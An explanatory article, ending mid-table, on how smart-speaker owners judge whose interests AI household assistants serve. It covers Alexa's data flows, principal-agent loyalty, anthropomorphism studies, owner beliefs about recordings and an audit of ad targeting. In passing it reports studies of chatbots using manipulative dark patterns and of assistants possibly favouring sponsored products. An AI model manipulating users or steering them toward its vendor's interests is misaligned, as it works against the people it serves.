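# How People Judge Whom AI-Enabled Household Devices Serve

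## What is hidden agency in a household device?

Many smart speakers, televisions, cameras and kitchen appliances now respond to speech, recommend things to watch or buy, and place orders. Much of their software runs on company servers, and one request can involve several businesses besides the one named on the box, each with its own interests. People who live with the devices form beliefs about those interests, usually without seeing any of the data being sent, and they can be too suspicious as easily as too trusting.

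A smart speaker is the clearest example of this arrangement. It is a loudspeaker with microphones, through which people talk to a voice assistant. Amazon's speaker is the Echo and its assistant is Alexa. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 46 million Echos in the United States and more than 200,000 apps for them, which Amazon calls skills. Amazon is the vendor, or first party, because it makes the device and runs the assistant. Most other companies that receive data or act through the speaker, including the developers of many skills, are third parties.

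### The path of one request

Before someone says, "Alexa, order coffee," an Alexa smart speaker holds only a short stretch of sound in temporary memory and continuously overwrites it. Software on the device compares that sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, "Alexa". When they match, the device connects to Amazon's servers, turns on a blue light, and then sends the audio, starting from a fraction of a second before the wake word. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes this sequence, and the company's current *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe much the same one. Some newer settings let a person make a follow-up request without repeating the wake word.

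On the servers, larger models check for the wake word again and drop the audio if they find no match. Owners cannot keep this stage inside the house. Since 28 March 2025, Alexa devices have sent every recorded request to the cloud as part of Amazon's push to add new AI features and make the speakers profitable (Reid, 2025, *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*).

Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. Another program works out what the speaker wants (a purchase) and the details (coffee, perhaps a brand), and passes the request on. The request may go to Amazon's own store or, if the customer names a café's skill, to the café. If the customer names no skill, Amazon may send the content of the request to several skills and launch the one it judges best able to respond. A skill's developer receives that content, sometimes as a transcript, but not the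 recording. With Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant, Amazon may add information from earlier conversations. In the company's example, a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Amazon adds that the customer has been discussing snorkelling gear and beaches.

Who receives the customer's information depends on how the coffee is sold. When the café sells it through its skill, using payment details stored with Amazon, Amazon may give the café the customer's name, email address, phone number, shipping and billing addresses, and the last four digits of the payment card. The full card details go to a payment processor, which few customers would think to name. A skill can also recommend a bag of coffee from Amazon's store. The developer picks the product, and Alexa completes the sale. Amazon's *Getting Started and Basics* presents this arrangement to developers as an additional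 source of revenue. Amazon, not the developer, picks the seller, based on "the best combination of provider, cost, and shipping", according to its *Alexa Shopping Kit FAQ*.

Amazon logs the order by storing the recording, the transcript and the reply under the customer's account, and the customer can delete them. But Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* lists much that may remain after deletion, including records of what Alexa did and which products the customer searched for, and anything the skill's developer kept. If a customer chooses to save no recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days. Amazon's staff or contractors review a very small sample of interactions to correct the system, and the company may use shopping requests to improve its product search. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026)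 points out that anyone with the account's password can also open the log. That person may be a grandchild or whoever set up the speaker.

The customer gets coffee without picking up a phone, and the café or the seller gets a sale. The payment processor gets a transaction, and a relative with the password gets a record of what others in the house have asked for. Amazon may earn from the sale as a retailer, and it also collects speech for training its models and learns something about what the household buys.

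### How vendors earn money from a device

A vendor can earn money from device sales, subscriptions, shopping, advertising, and data that improves its other products. Amazon earns from all of these through Alexa. For example, it charges a subscription for an emergency helpline, and it tells customers that someone who orders paper towels might later see or hear advertisements for cleaning products. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) describes how this mix weakens the old assumption that people who paid for a product could fairly expect it to work in their interest. Users have less reason to expect this when a company provides a service at no direct charge and earns from it later through data, advertising or steered purchases, and they often cannot see where the money comes from.

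In the coffee order, the customer wants good coffee at a low price, but a vendor that takes a share of sales or sells advertising may earn more if the customer buys a more expensive brand. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) finds this conflict in Alexa for Shopping. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, the company introduced this assistant in May 2026, and it shares its memory with Alexa on Echo speakers. Amazon has reason to keep shoppers inside its app and to favour its advertising partners, and it does not tell users how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against others. The paper gives evidence of an incentive but documents no case in which the assistant gave worse advice because of it, and finding out whether it does would require measurement.

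### Principals, loyalty and hidden agency

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a decision to another party, the agent, as shareholders do to a manager. The usual difficulty, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains, is that the principal cannot observe whether the agent's actions faithfully serve her. Economists call this hidden action or moral hazard. A household device complicates this because it has more than one principal, meaning all the parties on whose behalf it acts. For the coffee order, these include the customer, Amazon, the café and possibly an advertiser.

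Hidden agency occurs when a device acts on behalf of a party whose role the user does not recognise. It differs from hidden action, in which an employer, for example, cannot see how hard an employee works but knows who is paying the wages. A person ordering coffee through a device may not know that the café or the advertiser has any role.

Whether agency is hidden depends on what the user recognises, so it need not be secret. Amazon has a page for developers that gives the rule it uses to choose a seller. If a software engineer knows the rule but her father, who uses the same speaker, does not, the choice of seller is hidden agency only for him. Hidden agency is also not necessarily harmful. The payment processor is hidden from most customers but does what they would want.

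"Agency" here means acting for somebody else, as in "travel agency", so the term does not imply that the device has a mind. Aguirre and colleagues remark that an AI assistant, unlike a doctor or a lawyer, presumably has no interests of its own, such as salary or pride. The interests it serves belong to people and companies, who need not be malicious. A company can build a device that favours its own shop simply because that is the shop it knows how to connect.

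Loyalty is whose interest a device favours when the interests of its principals conflict. Lawyers use the word more strictly, for a duty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the case of a shopping agent with secret instructions to prefer certain sellers even when a lower price is available. The user gets the item within the limits she set and notices nothing wrong. Under agency law, she has still been harmed, because the benefits of an agent's work should go to its principal. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) is stricter, holding that a conflict of interest breaches the duty whether or not it produces harm. The first definition is more useful for describing what a device does, because a vendor can have a conflict of interest and the device can still pick the cheapest coffee. Users are poorly placed to tell whether a conflict has affected the device's choice. *Governing AI Agents*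 (2025) observes that they might not even know a conflict is possible, which is why the law of fiduciaries (people bound to act in another's interest) is meant to bring conflicts into the open before they do damage.

### What it means to trust a device

Someone who says "I trust my speaker" could mean several things. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises a model by the information-systems researcher Harrison McKnight and colleagues, which divides trust in an online shop into beliefs about its competence, benevolence and integrity. For a speaker, competence means that it works well, for example that it hears "coffee" and orders coffee. Benevolence means that the device and the companies behind it act in the user's interest. Integrity means that the companies follow acceptable principles, including keeping their promises.

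A person can judge one of these qualities correctly and misjudge another. Suppose a customer's coffee always arrives the next morning, and she concludes that the assistant finds her the best deal. She is right about its competence, but if the assistant favours a more expensive brand that pays for the placement, she is wrong about its benevolence, and punctual deliveries won't reveal the mistake. Her neighbour believes, correctly, that Amazon wants to sell him things, and infers that the microphone button on his speaker is a sham. Amazon states that the circuit can power either the red "off" light or the microphones, never both. If the company built the circuit that way, the button keeps Amazon's promise to turn off the microphones, even though he is right about the company's motive.

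Surveys can partly distinguish between kinds of trust in a device. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) asked 268 users to imagine a series of failures and to rate the assistant's ability, benevolence and integrity from 0 to 100 after each. Compared with failures to wake up, failures to capture speech correctly lowered ratings of ability and benevolence but had no measurable effect on ratings of integrity. However, the benevolence question asked how confident users were that the assistant "is designed to satisfy the commands its users give". A speaker could satisfy every command and still serve an advertiser, so a high benevolence rating is little evidence of whom the device serves.

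Some evidence suggests that people rarely bring up whom a device serves unless prompted. *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) studied online workshops where families learned to program Alexa, and sorted participants' reasons for trusting or distrusting such assistants. Midway through the workshops, 43% of the reasons concerned competence, 34% predictability and 23% integrity, while none concerned benevolence. Researchers also repeatedly asked whether Alexa gives correct information, which may have led participants to focus on competence, and families who sign up for a programming workshop are not typical.

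Many people evidently judge a voice assistant differently from the company behind it. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021) argues that trusting Alexa while distrusting Amazon, or the reverse, makes little sense, because Amazon receives whatever Alexa receives. Yet its survey found only a moderate correlation between trust in the assistant and trust in the company (0.48 for Alexa and Amazon and 0.39 for Google's assistant and Google, where 1 is a perfect match).

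### Mental models, folk theories and information flows

People base these judgments on a mental model, their working picture of how a device operates and who is involved. The model can be wrong in many places and still be good enough for tasks such as ordering coffee. Researchers use the term "folk theories" for informal explanations of a technology that circulate among people who seldom test them. Seymour and Such (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, mention two about voice assistants: that hackers threaten privacy more than the companies' own data collection does, and that speakers use nearby conversation to target advertising.

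To compare a mental model with what a device does, one needs a way of writing down both. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity supplies one. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where the norms of a social setting decide what is appropriate. Five parameters describe a flow, and the café's part of the coffee order fills them in like this:

| Parameter | In the coffee order |
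|---|---|
| Sender | Amazon |
| Recipient | The café that runs the skill |
| Subject | The customer |
| Type of information | Name, delivery address, what she ordered |
| Conditions (Nissenbaum's "transmission principle") | The customer has agreed, and the café needs the details to deliver |

Changing one of the five parameters can change the judgment. Most people expect a café to know where to deliver, but many would see it as a violation if the same address and order went to a health insurer, even though the information is no more sensitive. The scheme also shows where a mental model has gaps. Cuadra and colleagues interviewed five older adults using cards based on the parameters and found that participants did not know who could access their data (the recipient) and had difficulty telling built-in functions from third-party apps.

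But information flows are only part of the issue. An assistant that puts a more expensive coffee at the top of its suggestions may send no new data to anyone. Contextual integrity is of little help with that case, where the question is whether the assistant is loyal to its user.

### Three ways to be wrong

A missed interest is the error of overlooking a party whom the device serves. Abdi, Ramokapane and Such (2019), in *More than Smart Speakers*, asked 17 owners to explain how their speakers handled requests. Of the 11 who used third-party skills such as Spotify, 10 left the skill's provider out of the explanation. The sample is small, but the omission is notable because these people were using the provider's service by name.

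An imagined interest is a hidden purpose that people wrongly attribute to a device. For example, someone on television says "Alex" during dinner, and a speaker lights up because it falsely matched the name with its wake word. The family decides that Amazon switched it on to hear their conversation. Amazon may well have received a few seconds of that conversation, and the family has reason to mind that, but nobody deliberately switched the speaker on.

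A misplaced interest is a real interest that a person senses but attributes to the wrong party or mechanism. For example, someone orders coffee by voice, sees coffee advertisements the next day, and assumes the speaker is always recording. If the advertisements came from the logged order, the person is right to suspect an advertising interest but wrong about how it works. The error matters because the person may unplug the speaker at night and leave the advertising settings unchanged. A survey can easily miss this error if it asks only whether Amazon uses Alexa for advertising, since this person would answer yes and count as well informed.

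## Why do people treat a device as if it had intentions?

People may explain what a device did by what somebody wanted, as they would explain a neighbour's behaviour. A family whose speaker lights up during dinner may conclude that Amazon wanted to listen, and a customer whose coffee keeps arriving on time may conclude that Alexa is looking after her. The customer goes further than the family, because Amazon consists of people who want things, while Alexa presumably wants nothing. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing beliefs, desires or feelings to something that is not human. Eighty years of experiments show that people often do this easily, but it is much less clear whether it makes them worse judges of whom a device serves.

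### Motives in moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 female students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle opens and closes like a door. The students were asked only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a woman, but she arrives with another man. The two men fight, and she retreats into a room.

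Heider and Simmel asked another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar, and students whose own stories had the smaller shapes provoking the fight described it in much the same way. Another 44 students watched the film in reverse. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more, including one in which the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him.

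Heider and Simmel staged the film as a fight and a chase, so the experiment does not show that people find motives in every movement. But 35 of 36 viewers agreed about the character of a piece of cardboard, which shows that agreement is weak evidence of a motive. If thousands of owners suspect the same thing of their speakers, it may simply be because they saw the same light come on unprompted.

### Predicting a machine by its goals

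The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that treating an object as an agent could be sensible. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) quotes his description of this method, which he called the intentional stance. A person treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The alternatives are to predict its behavior from its physics or its design. Someone playing chess against a computer can't work through its circuits or code, but can expect it to defend its queen.

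The same method works on a voice assistant. A customer who thinks "Alexa wants to know which coffee I mean" correctly predicts the next question without needing to know how speech recognition works. But the method requires her to assume a desire, and it is easy to assume the wrong one. If she assumes that the assistant wants to save her money, she will expect it to suggest the cheapest bag. Her neighbour, who assumes that it wants Amazon to earn more, will expect an expensive one. Both are taking the intentional stance, and only a record of what the assistant suggests could show which of them predicts better. People can therefore talk about a device as if it had goals and still judge its loyalty accurately, provided the goals they attribute to it are those of the right principal.

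### When a gadget seems to have a mind

People do not treat every object this way all the time. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain the variation in *On seeing human* (2007), which names three causes:

- **Elicited agent knowledge** is how readily ideas about people come to mind and seem to fit the object. A speaker with a voice and a woman's name prompts such ideas more than a washing machine does.
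- **Effectance motivation** is the wish to explain and predict what is going on.
- **Sociality motivation** is the wish for company.

Effectance has the best support. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a car, whose state of mind nobody thinks about until the morning it won't start. Waytz describes several tests of the idea. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to attribute minds to them. In three other studies, people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones. People who were paid to predict a robot's behaviour rated it as more humanlike than unpaid viewers did.

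People seem less likely to attribute intentions to objects they control. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson that Waytz also describes, people watched an electromagnet move marbles. Those who operated the magnet rarely spoke of the marbles as having intentions, while those who had no control over it did so significantly more often. Bad outcomes can also lead people to infer intentions. In money games against an unknown partner, players who lost or received an unfair share were more likely to infer that they were playing against an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer.

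Much of this evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the theory, so a later test by others is especially valuable. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, surveyed 885 Americans and found that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they saw them as harder to control. The survey gave little support to the sociality part of the theory. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), by Epley and others, had reported that lonely people saw more humanlike qualities in gadgets, and a replication with 178 people, *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, found the same link. Xiao and colleagues, with about five times as many participants, found little or no link. They measured lasting loneliness and did not try to make anyone feel lonely,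 so temporary loneliness may still have an effect. Still, their result gives little reason to assume that people who talk to their speakers as companions do so because they are lonely.

Smart speakers often fail in ways their owners might try to explain. In one analysis of usage logs that Seymour and Such cite, 26% of requests to Alexa came quickly after another request, a typical sign that the previous one had failed, and nearly a tenth of the rest were misfires or speech that Alexa could not process. If the effectance account is right, owners will look for a purpose mainly when the speaker fails, even though there often isn't one. They would then imagine interests that aren't there, as in the family's theory about dinner.

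Attributing a purpose to something also makes people feel that they understand it. Waytz and his colleagues showed people short films of a puppy, a robot, a moving alarm clock and some animated shapes, and had them describe two in human terms and two objectively. Afterwards, people felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. The study leaves open whether their predictions improved. An owner who is satisfied with such an explanation of her speaker's behavior has less reason to check the voice log.

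### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people respond socially to computers without believing that computers have minds, a claim known as "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called these responses mindless, meaning that people apply social habits, including gender stereotypes, without thinking. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, attributed them to evolution, arguing that human brains developed when only living things behaved socially and have not had time to adapt to machines that do.

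The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to a computer. A desktop computer taught each student 20 facts about American life, gave a 12-question test and reported that the student had got eight right. It then displayed praise of its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and others on an identical one in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. People tend to give kinder answers when the person they are judging is the one asking, and the students seemed to extend this courtesy to the machine. The researchers had kept human cues to a minimum, so the computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer".

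Each group had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people in the Netherlands and found no difference between the groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. In one study Heyselaar cites, people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and rated both its likeability and their intimacy with it lower with each conversation.

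The novelty explanation would account for some of the mixed results in this field, but it is rather loose, since a text chatbot in 2003 has to count as familiar and a lost robot asking for directions in 2016 has to count as new. Heyselaar also suggests that, because people now expect computers to share data over the internet, participants may have assumed that the first machine would receive what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. The scores fit this explanation, because both Dutch groups were about as generous as the polite group in the original study.

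The replication undermines the claim that everyone reacts this way to any computer, regardless of experience. It provides little evidence about devices that speak, and direct replications of the other experiments are still needed. One of those experiments is particularly relevant to smart speakers. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), Nass and colleagues reported that people treated different voices on a computer as distinct agents. If people count agents by voice, an assistant that uses the same voice for its maker's functions and another company's skill will seem to be a single party. This might help explain why most of the skill users Abdi and colleagues interviewed left the skill's provider out of their account, though the interviews did not test this explanation.

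### "She" and "it"

*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 117 papers, found that people call voice assistants both "she" and "it", but mostly use "it" and other impersonal words. In one of the studies it describes, older adults with an Echo at home treated the device as a person when socializing with it and as an object the rest of the time. This suggests that people were responding to the situation more than expressing a settled view of what Alexa is.

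Drawings vary just as much. Seymour and Such mention studies in which adults and children drew their assistants as humans, machines and even satellites. The drawings also raise the question of whether people imagine one Alexa that talks to everybody or a separate Alexa in each home, which can't be determined from the pronouns they use. Someone who pictures her own private Alexa may find it harder to see that one company runs them all.

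The way people talk about a device is weak evidence of what they believe about it. People call ships "she" and swear at printers. Seymour and colleagues report that researchers often attribute the use of personal pronouns for assistants to social habits that have become reflexes. They also report that people often keep personifying an assistant after learning how it works, which suggests that ignorance is not the cause. Children also distinguish assistants from people in some ways. In one study, they took an assistant's compliments as real but attributed its cleverest abilities to human interference. In another, they shared news of their progress with human partners but not with voice assistants, which they recognised did not care about it. These children understood the human role behind the device better than their behaviour towards it would suggest.

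### What people tell a device that feels like company

Treating a device as a person might still affect what people share with it. Researchers call the feeling that a device is a social being "social presence". According to Seymour and Such, earlier work has linked personifying an assistant to telling it more and feeling more comfortable sharing information. One possible explanation is that a friendly voice makes people less cautious.

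*Smart Speakers Require Smart Management* (Xu, Chan-Olmsted and Liu, 2022) surveyed 991 smart-speaker users, most of them with an Amazon device, and found no link between how much social presence people experienced and how much they worried about privacy. The researchers had expected more social presence to bring more worry, since a person might repeat what they hear. Yet people who experienced more social presence reported reviewing their privacy settings and deleting their history somewhat more often, and were somewhat more likely to withhold information such as their phone number. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the ordinary caution people use with an acquaintance who has given them no cause for alarm.

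The two findings are compatible. Xu and colleagues asked about settings and precautions, not about what people say aloud, and a person could talk freely to a speaker and later delete the recordings. They also surveyed people at only one point in time, so their results cannot show that social presence caused the caution. For example, people who use a speaker for many things may both grow fond of it and spend more time in its app.

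In the terms of contextual integrity, a person who thinks of "Alexa" as the recipient of her secrets has named a recipient who does not exist. Xu and colleagues similarly describe the smart speaker as a co-owner of the user's private information. But one of their survey items was about withholding friends' contact details out of worry over "who would have access". Agreeing with that item makes sense only if the respondent is worried about somebody besides the speaker.

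### Does the personality hide the company?

A common argument is that a device's personality can hide the company behind it. A name, a voice and good manners encourage people to ask what they would ask about a new acquaintance, such as whether she is pleasant and whether she listens, rather than who pays her. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) calls a related danger "accountability shift": people hold the humanlike system responsible for what it does and overlook its developers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same case with a self-driving car, whose "poor judgment" people may discuss when they should be discussing the manufacturer. Neither work measures how often this happens.

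The closest experimental support is more than 25 years old. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave everyone the same interaction with a computer, but told some people they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people always thought of a programmer when using a computer, the instruction should have made no difference, but the two groups responded differently. A second study, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person on a network, had a similar result. People apparently treat the machine itself as the source unless somebody tells them otherwise, though a single remark about the people behind it was enough to change how they responded.

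People who don't think of a programmer may still know that a company profits. Diners can be charmed by a waiter without forgetting that the restaurant sets the prices. The moderate correlation between trust in Alexa and trust in Amazon can be read two ways. It could mean that liking Alexa distracts people from Amazon, but someone who rates the assistant highly and the company poorly plainly distinguishes between them. Midway through the Alexa programming workshops, families did not mention benevolence. Alexa's personality may be the reason, or the families may think just as little about whom a thermostat serves.

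Assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Alexa+, could strengthen the effect because they speak fluently and often refer to their own thoughts. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) measured how often such assistants used language that attributed a mind to themselves or to simulated users. Their messages attributed a mind to the assistant about 32% of the time and to the user about 75% of the time. Nass's computer, by contrast, never used language that implied a self. Because simulated users have no beliefs, these figures describe the language people will hear but not how they will interpret it.

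Two studies of real people suggest different answers. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined reactions to chatbots that used dark patterns, designs that manipulate users. When participants missed the manipulation or thought it normal, they more often held the model or the user responsible. Earlier research cited in the study found that people overwhelmingly blame the company or its designers for dark patterns on conventional websites and apps. But in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which asked people about chatbots' apologies for errors, many participants easily distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. People may simply look for a culprit when an error is obvious, but have no reason to when manipulation succeeds.

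People can also overlook the company behind a device without giving the device a personality. One participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs* explained a chatbot's manipulative answer as the model's "nature to respond to input". This person treated the chatbot as a mechanism but still lost sight of the people who chose its design. Similarly, a customer who says "that's just how the algorithm works" about an expensive coffee misses the company's interest as much as one who says "Alexa likes this brand".

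Researchers have studied how people relate to assistants much more than whose interests people think the assistants serve. Seymour and colleagues reviewed 117 papers, published up to late 2021, and only one was mainly about conflicts of interest. A direct test of the argument would give two groups the same shopping advice, one from a named voice and the other as plain text, and then ask both groups who earns money if they follow it.

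## What do smart-speaker owners think happens to their recordings, and what does happen?

Beliefs about recordings are easier to check than beliefs about motives, because a company either keeps a recording or doesn't. In two American studies, researchers asked smart-speaker owners about storage, human review and advertising in 2017 and 2019, when the devices were fairly new. Amazon and Google have changed some of their practices since then, so an answer that was wrong in 2019 may now be correct.

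### What owners believed

*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) draws on interviews with 17 smart-speaker owners and 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided not to. The owners kept a diary of their speaker use for a week in July 2017, and the researchers then interviewed them at home.

Few owners brought up privacy on their own. When the interviewers did, many owners reasoned that recording everything said in a house would take too much storage and computing power, so the company could only be recording commands. They also thought nobody would care what they said. They were right that the company doesn't record continuously, but the storage argument is irrelevant to what it does with the commands. One owner instead assumed that companies record everything because they "haven't found all the use cases yet".

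Most participants said they would be uncomfortable if companies used their commands to target ads, and two owners said they had not seen any such ads. Owners trusted the companies not to pass their commands to third parties, although skill developers were already receiving them.

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) measured some of these beliefs in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*. In February 2019 they surveyed 116 owners, about two thirds with Amazon speakers and the rest with Google ones. Each owner installed a browser extension that fetched recordings from their account and presented five at random during the survey. Owners could therefore answer with a particular request in mind, such as a child asking for a song, instead of having to imagine surveillance in general. The researchers never received the recordings.

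At the time, both companies kept recordings indefinitely unless the owner deleted them. Only 48.3% of the owners knew this, while 41.4% thought the company saved recordings temporarily, 4.3% thought it did not save them at all, and 6% were unsure. One owner who had not known about the storage was "kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording". TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes* later reported that Amazon had told US senator Chris Coons that it kept recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them.

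Owners also rated several possible uses of each recording they heard:

| Use of the recording | Share of recordings for which owners found it unacceptable |
|---|---|
| A computer program checks quality | 15.3% |
| A person working for the company checks quality | 31.3% |
| The company keeps it forever | 47.4% |
| The company makes promotional offers of its own | 48.7% |
| The company adds features powered by other companies | 49.7% |
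| The company passes on promotional offers from other companies | 64.6% |

Malkin and colleagues describe the owners as strongly opposed to advertising. That description fits offers from other companies better than offers from the speaker's own maker, which owners rejected for slightly less than half of the recordings. Owners answered nearly the same way when asked about using only the transcript. They seem to have objected more to their words being used for advertising than to anyone having the sound of their voices. This matters because companies often promise to keep only the audio away from advertising.

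Few owners could have known about human review. Amazon employed people to transcribe requests and compare them with Alexa's own transcripts, but the public learned of this only after the survey. Malkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which a large fraction of users believed that no human would have access to their household devices' voice recordings.

The survey measured what owners wanted regarding advertising, but not how many thought their recordings were already used for it. Two owners worried that companies had used recordings of them for personalised advertising, and four thought a company's promise to "improve" its services was code for advertising.

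The owners came from a website where people do small paid tasks. They controlled their own speakers and were willing to install unfamiliar software. They probably knew more about technology and worried less about privacy than the average owner. People who live with a speaker that someone else set up may know even less about what happens to their recordings.

### How researchers audited the Echo

Outsiders had little direct evidence about whether Amazon used what people said to their speakers for advertising. An Echo encrypts its traffic, and once data reaches Amazon's servers nobody outside the company can follow it. Iqbal and colleagues got around this by creating ten fictional customers and watching how advertisers treated them. They worked in five steps:

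1. They gave each fictional customer, or persona, its own Amazon account, Echo, browser profile and internet address. Nine personas had an interest, such as fashion, dating, religion or connected cars. The tenth was a control that used no skills.
2. For each interest, they installed the 50 skills with the most reviews in that category, and a computer voice spoke the sample commands that the developers had listed.
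3. A router recorded which servers each Echo contacted, though the encryption hid what the Echo sent.
4. A browser logged in to each persona's Amazon account and visited 200 websites that auction their advertising space.
5. They asked Amazon three times for the data it held on each persona, including any advertising interests it had inferred.

The researchers used the auctions to detect information they could not observe directly. When a page loads, advertisers bid for the space on it, and on these websites the bids pass through the visitor's browser, which can record them. Earlier work had shown that advertisers usually bid more for a visitor they know something about. If a persona attracted higher bids than the control after talking to its Echo, information about those conversations had probably influenced the bidding.

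Because bids also vary with the day, the website and the position on the page, the researchers collected them for all ten personas at the same time and compared only ad spaces that had loaded for every persona. They discarded changes that the websites made to the browser profiles, so that the browsing could not create new interests. They collected bids six times after installing the skills and 25 times after talking to them. They chose the websites from a list dated September 2021, so their results describe Amazon's practice at about that time.

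### What the audit found

Installing skills made no detectable difference to the bids, but talking to them did. After the interactions, six of the nine personas attracted significantly higher bids than the control, and the pet owner's median bid was about five times the control's. Overall, bids for the smart-home, wine and health personas did not differ significantly from the control's. The paper's abstract mentions bids up to 30 times higher, which compares the highest bids for the health persona with the control's average.

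Amazon's own files are more direct evidence than auction prices. After the conversations, Amazon listed the fashion persona's interests as fashion, beauty and video entertainment. It listed the smart-home persona's as electronics, DIY, and home and kitchen, and later added pet supplies. For the health persona it listed only DIY and tools, and it returned no interests for the other six. Fashion was the only persona with both listed interests and significantly higher bids. Still, the files alone show that Amazon inferred advertising interests from what people did with a speaker, even if some of its guesses were poor.

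Some advertisements also matched the conversations. Only the health persona saw Amazon advertisements for a dehumidifier and essential oils, and its skills included one about air quality and one about essential oils. But the researchers had to judge such matches by eye, and the essential-oils advertisement appeared only once.

Amazon was better placed than anyone else to use this information. All 446 skills that loaded contacted Amazon's servers, while only 31 contacted third parties, including companies that specialise in audio advertising and tracking. The navigation persona attracted significantly higher bids even though its skills contacted only Amazon.

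The audit's best-known figures on sharing come from the browser, not from the Echo. A cookie is a small file that holds a company's identifier for someone's browser. Companies "sync" cookies by matching their identifiers, which lets them recognise the same person and combine what they know. The researchers found that 41 advertisers synced their cookies with Amazon, and that those advertisers also synced with 247 other third parties. Amazon did not sync its own cookies with any of them.

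These are counts of the routes by which information about a speaker's owner could spread, not of the companies that received any. The researchers also checked data from an earlier study and found that Amazon's cookie syncing was not unique to their experiment. As further evidence of sharing, they point out that the 41 partners bid more than other advertisers for most personas, as they might if Amazon had given them information. But the partners' average bid was also about three times that of other advertisers for the control, which had never used a skill, so the partners may simply bid more for everyone.

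Iqbal and colleagues used a computer to speak the requests and studied the record of which skills a persona installed and used, not how a voice sounded. They note that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings to target advertisements, although it had patented the idea. Owners who believed at the time that Amazon used their requests for advertising were right, but the audit provided no evidence that Amazon analysed their tone of voice for that purpose or that the speaker listened between requests.

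The researchers found nothing on Amazon's privacy pages about using Alexa interactions to target advertisements, so reading them would not have helped her. They did not report their findings to Amazon directly because the practice looked like part of the system's design, not an overlooked flaw. After Amazon learned of the first released version of the paper, it added the practice to its Alexa FAQs and privacy hub. This confirmed the audit's main finding, but not its suggestion that Amazon shared speaker data with the 41 partners.

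The evidence about Google is harder to interpret. Ma and Chen (2024), in *From Speech to Data*, gave Google speakers commands that revealed no interests and required no web search. In some cases, up to five of the eight categories that Google reported using to customise advertisements changed afterwards. Ma and Chen conclude that Google uses voice recordings for profiling, which contradicts Google's statement that it keeps audio separate from advertising. But *Echoes of Privacy* (2024), which tested Google Assistant, Alexa and Apple's Siri, found that Google sometimes assigned labels to users who had not interacted with it, and assigned different labels when the same questions were asked at different times. The changes that Ma and Chen found may therefore have had causes other than the commands.

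### What Amazon and Google say they do now

Until March 2025, Amazon let some owners keep their recordings off its servers with a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". According to SecurityWeek, the setting worked on only three models, and only for US customers with devices set to English. Amazon said that less than 0.03% of customers used it, but this is weak evidence that owners didn't care, since most of them could not have used it.

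Amazon moved affected owners who took no action to a setting called "Don't save recordings", according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Under that setting, the recording still goes to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request.

Google is replacing Google Assistant on its speakers with a new assistant, Gemini for Home. The two companies' current rules differ in several ways:

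| | Alexa and Alexa+ | Gemini for Home |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recordings | Amazon saves them unless the owner chooses otherwise; owners can have them deleted after 3 or 18 months | Google saves them only if the owner opts in |
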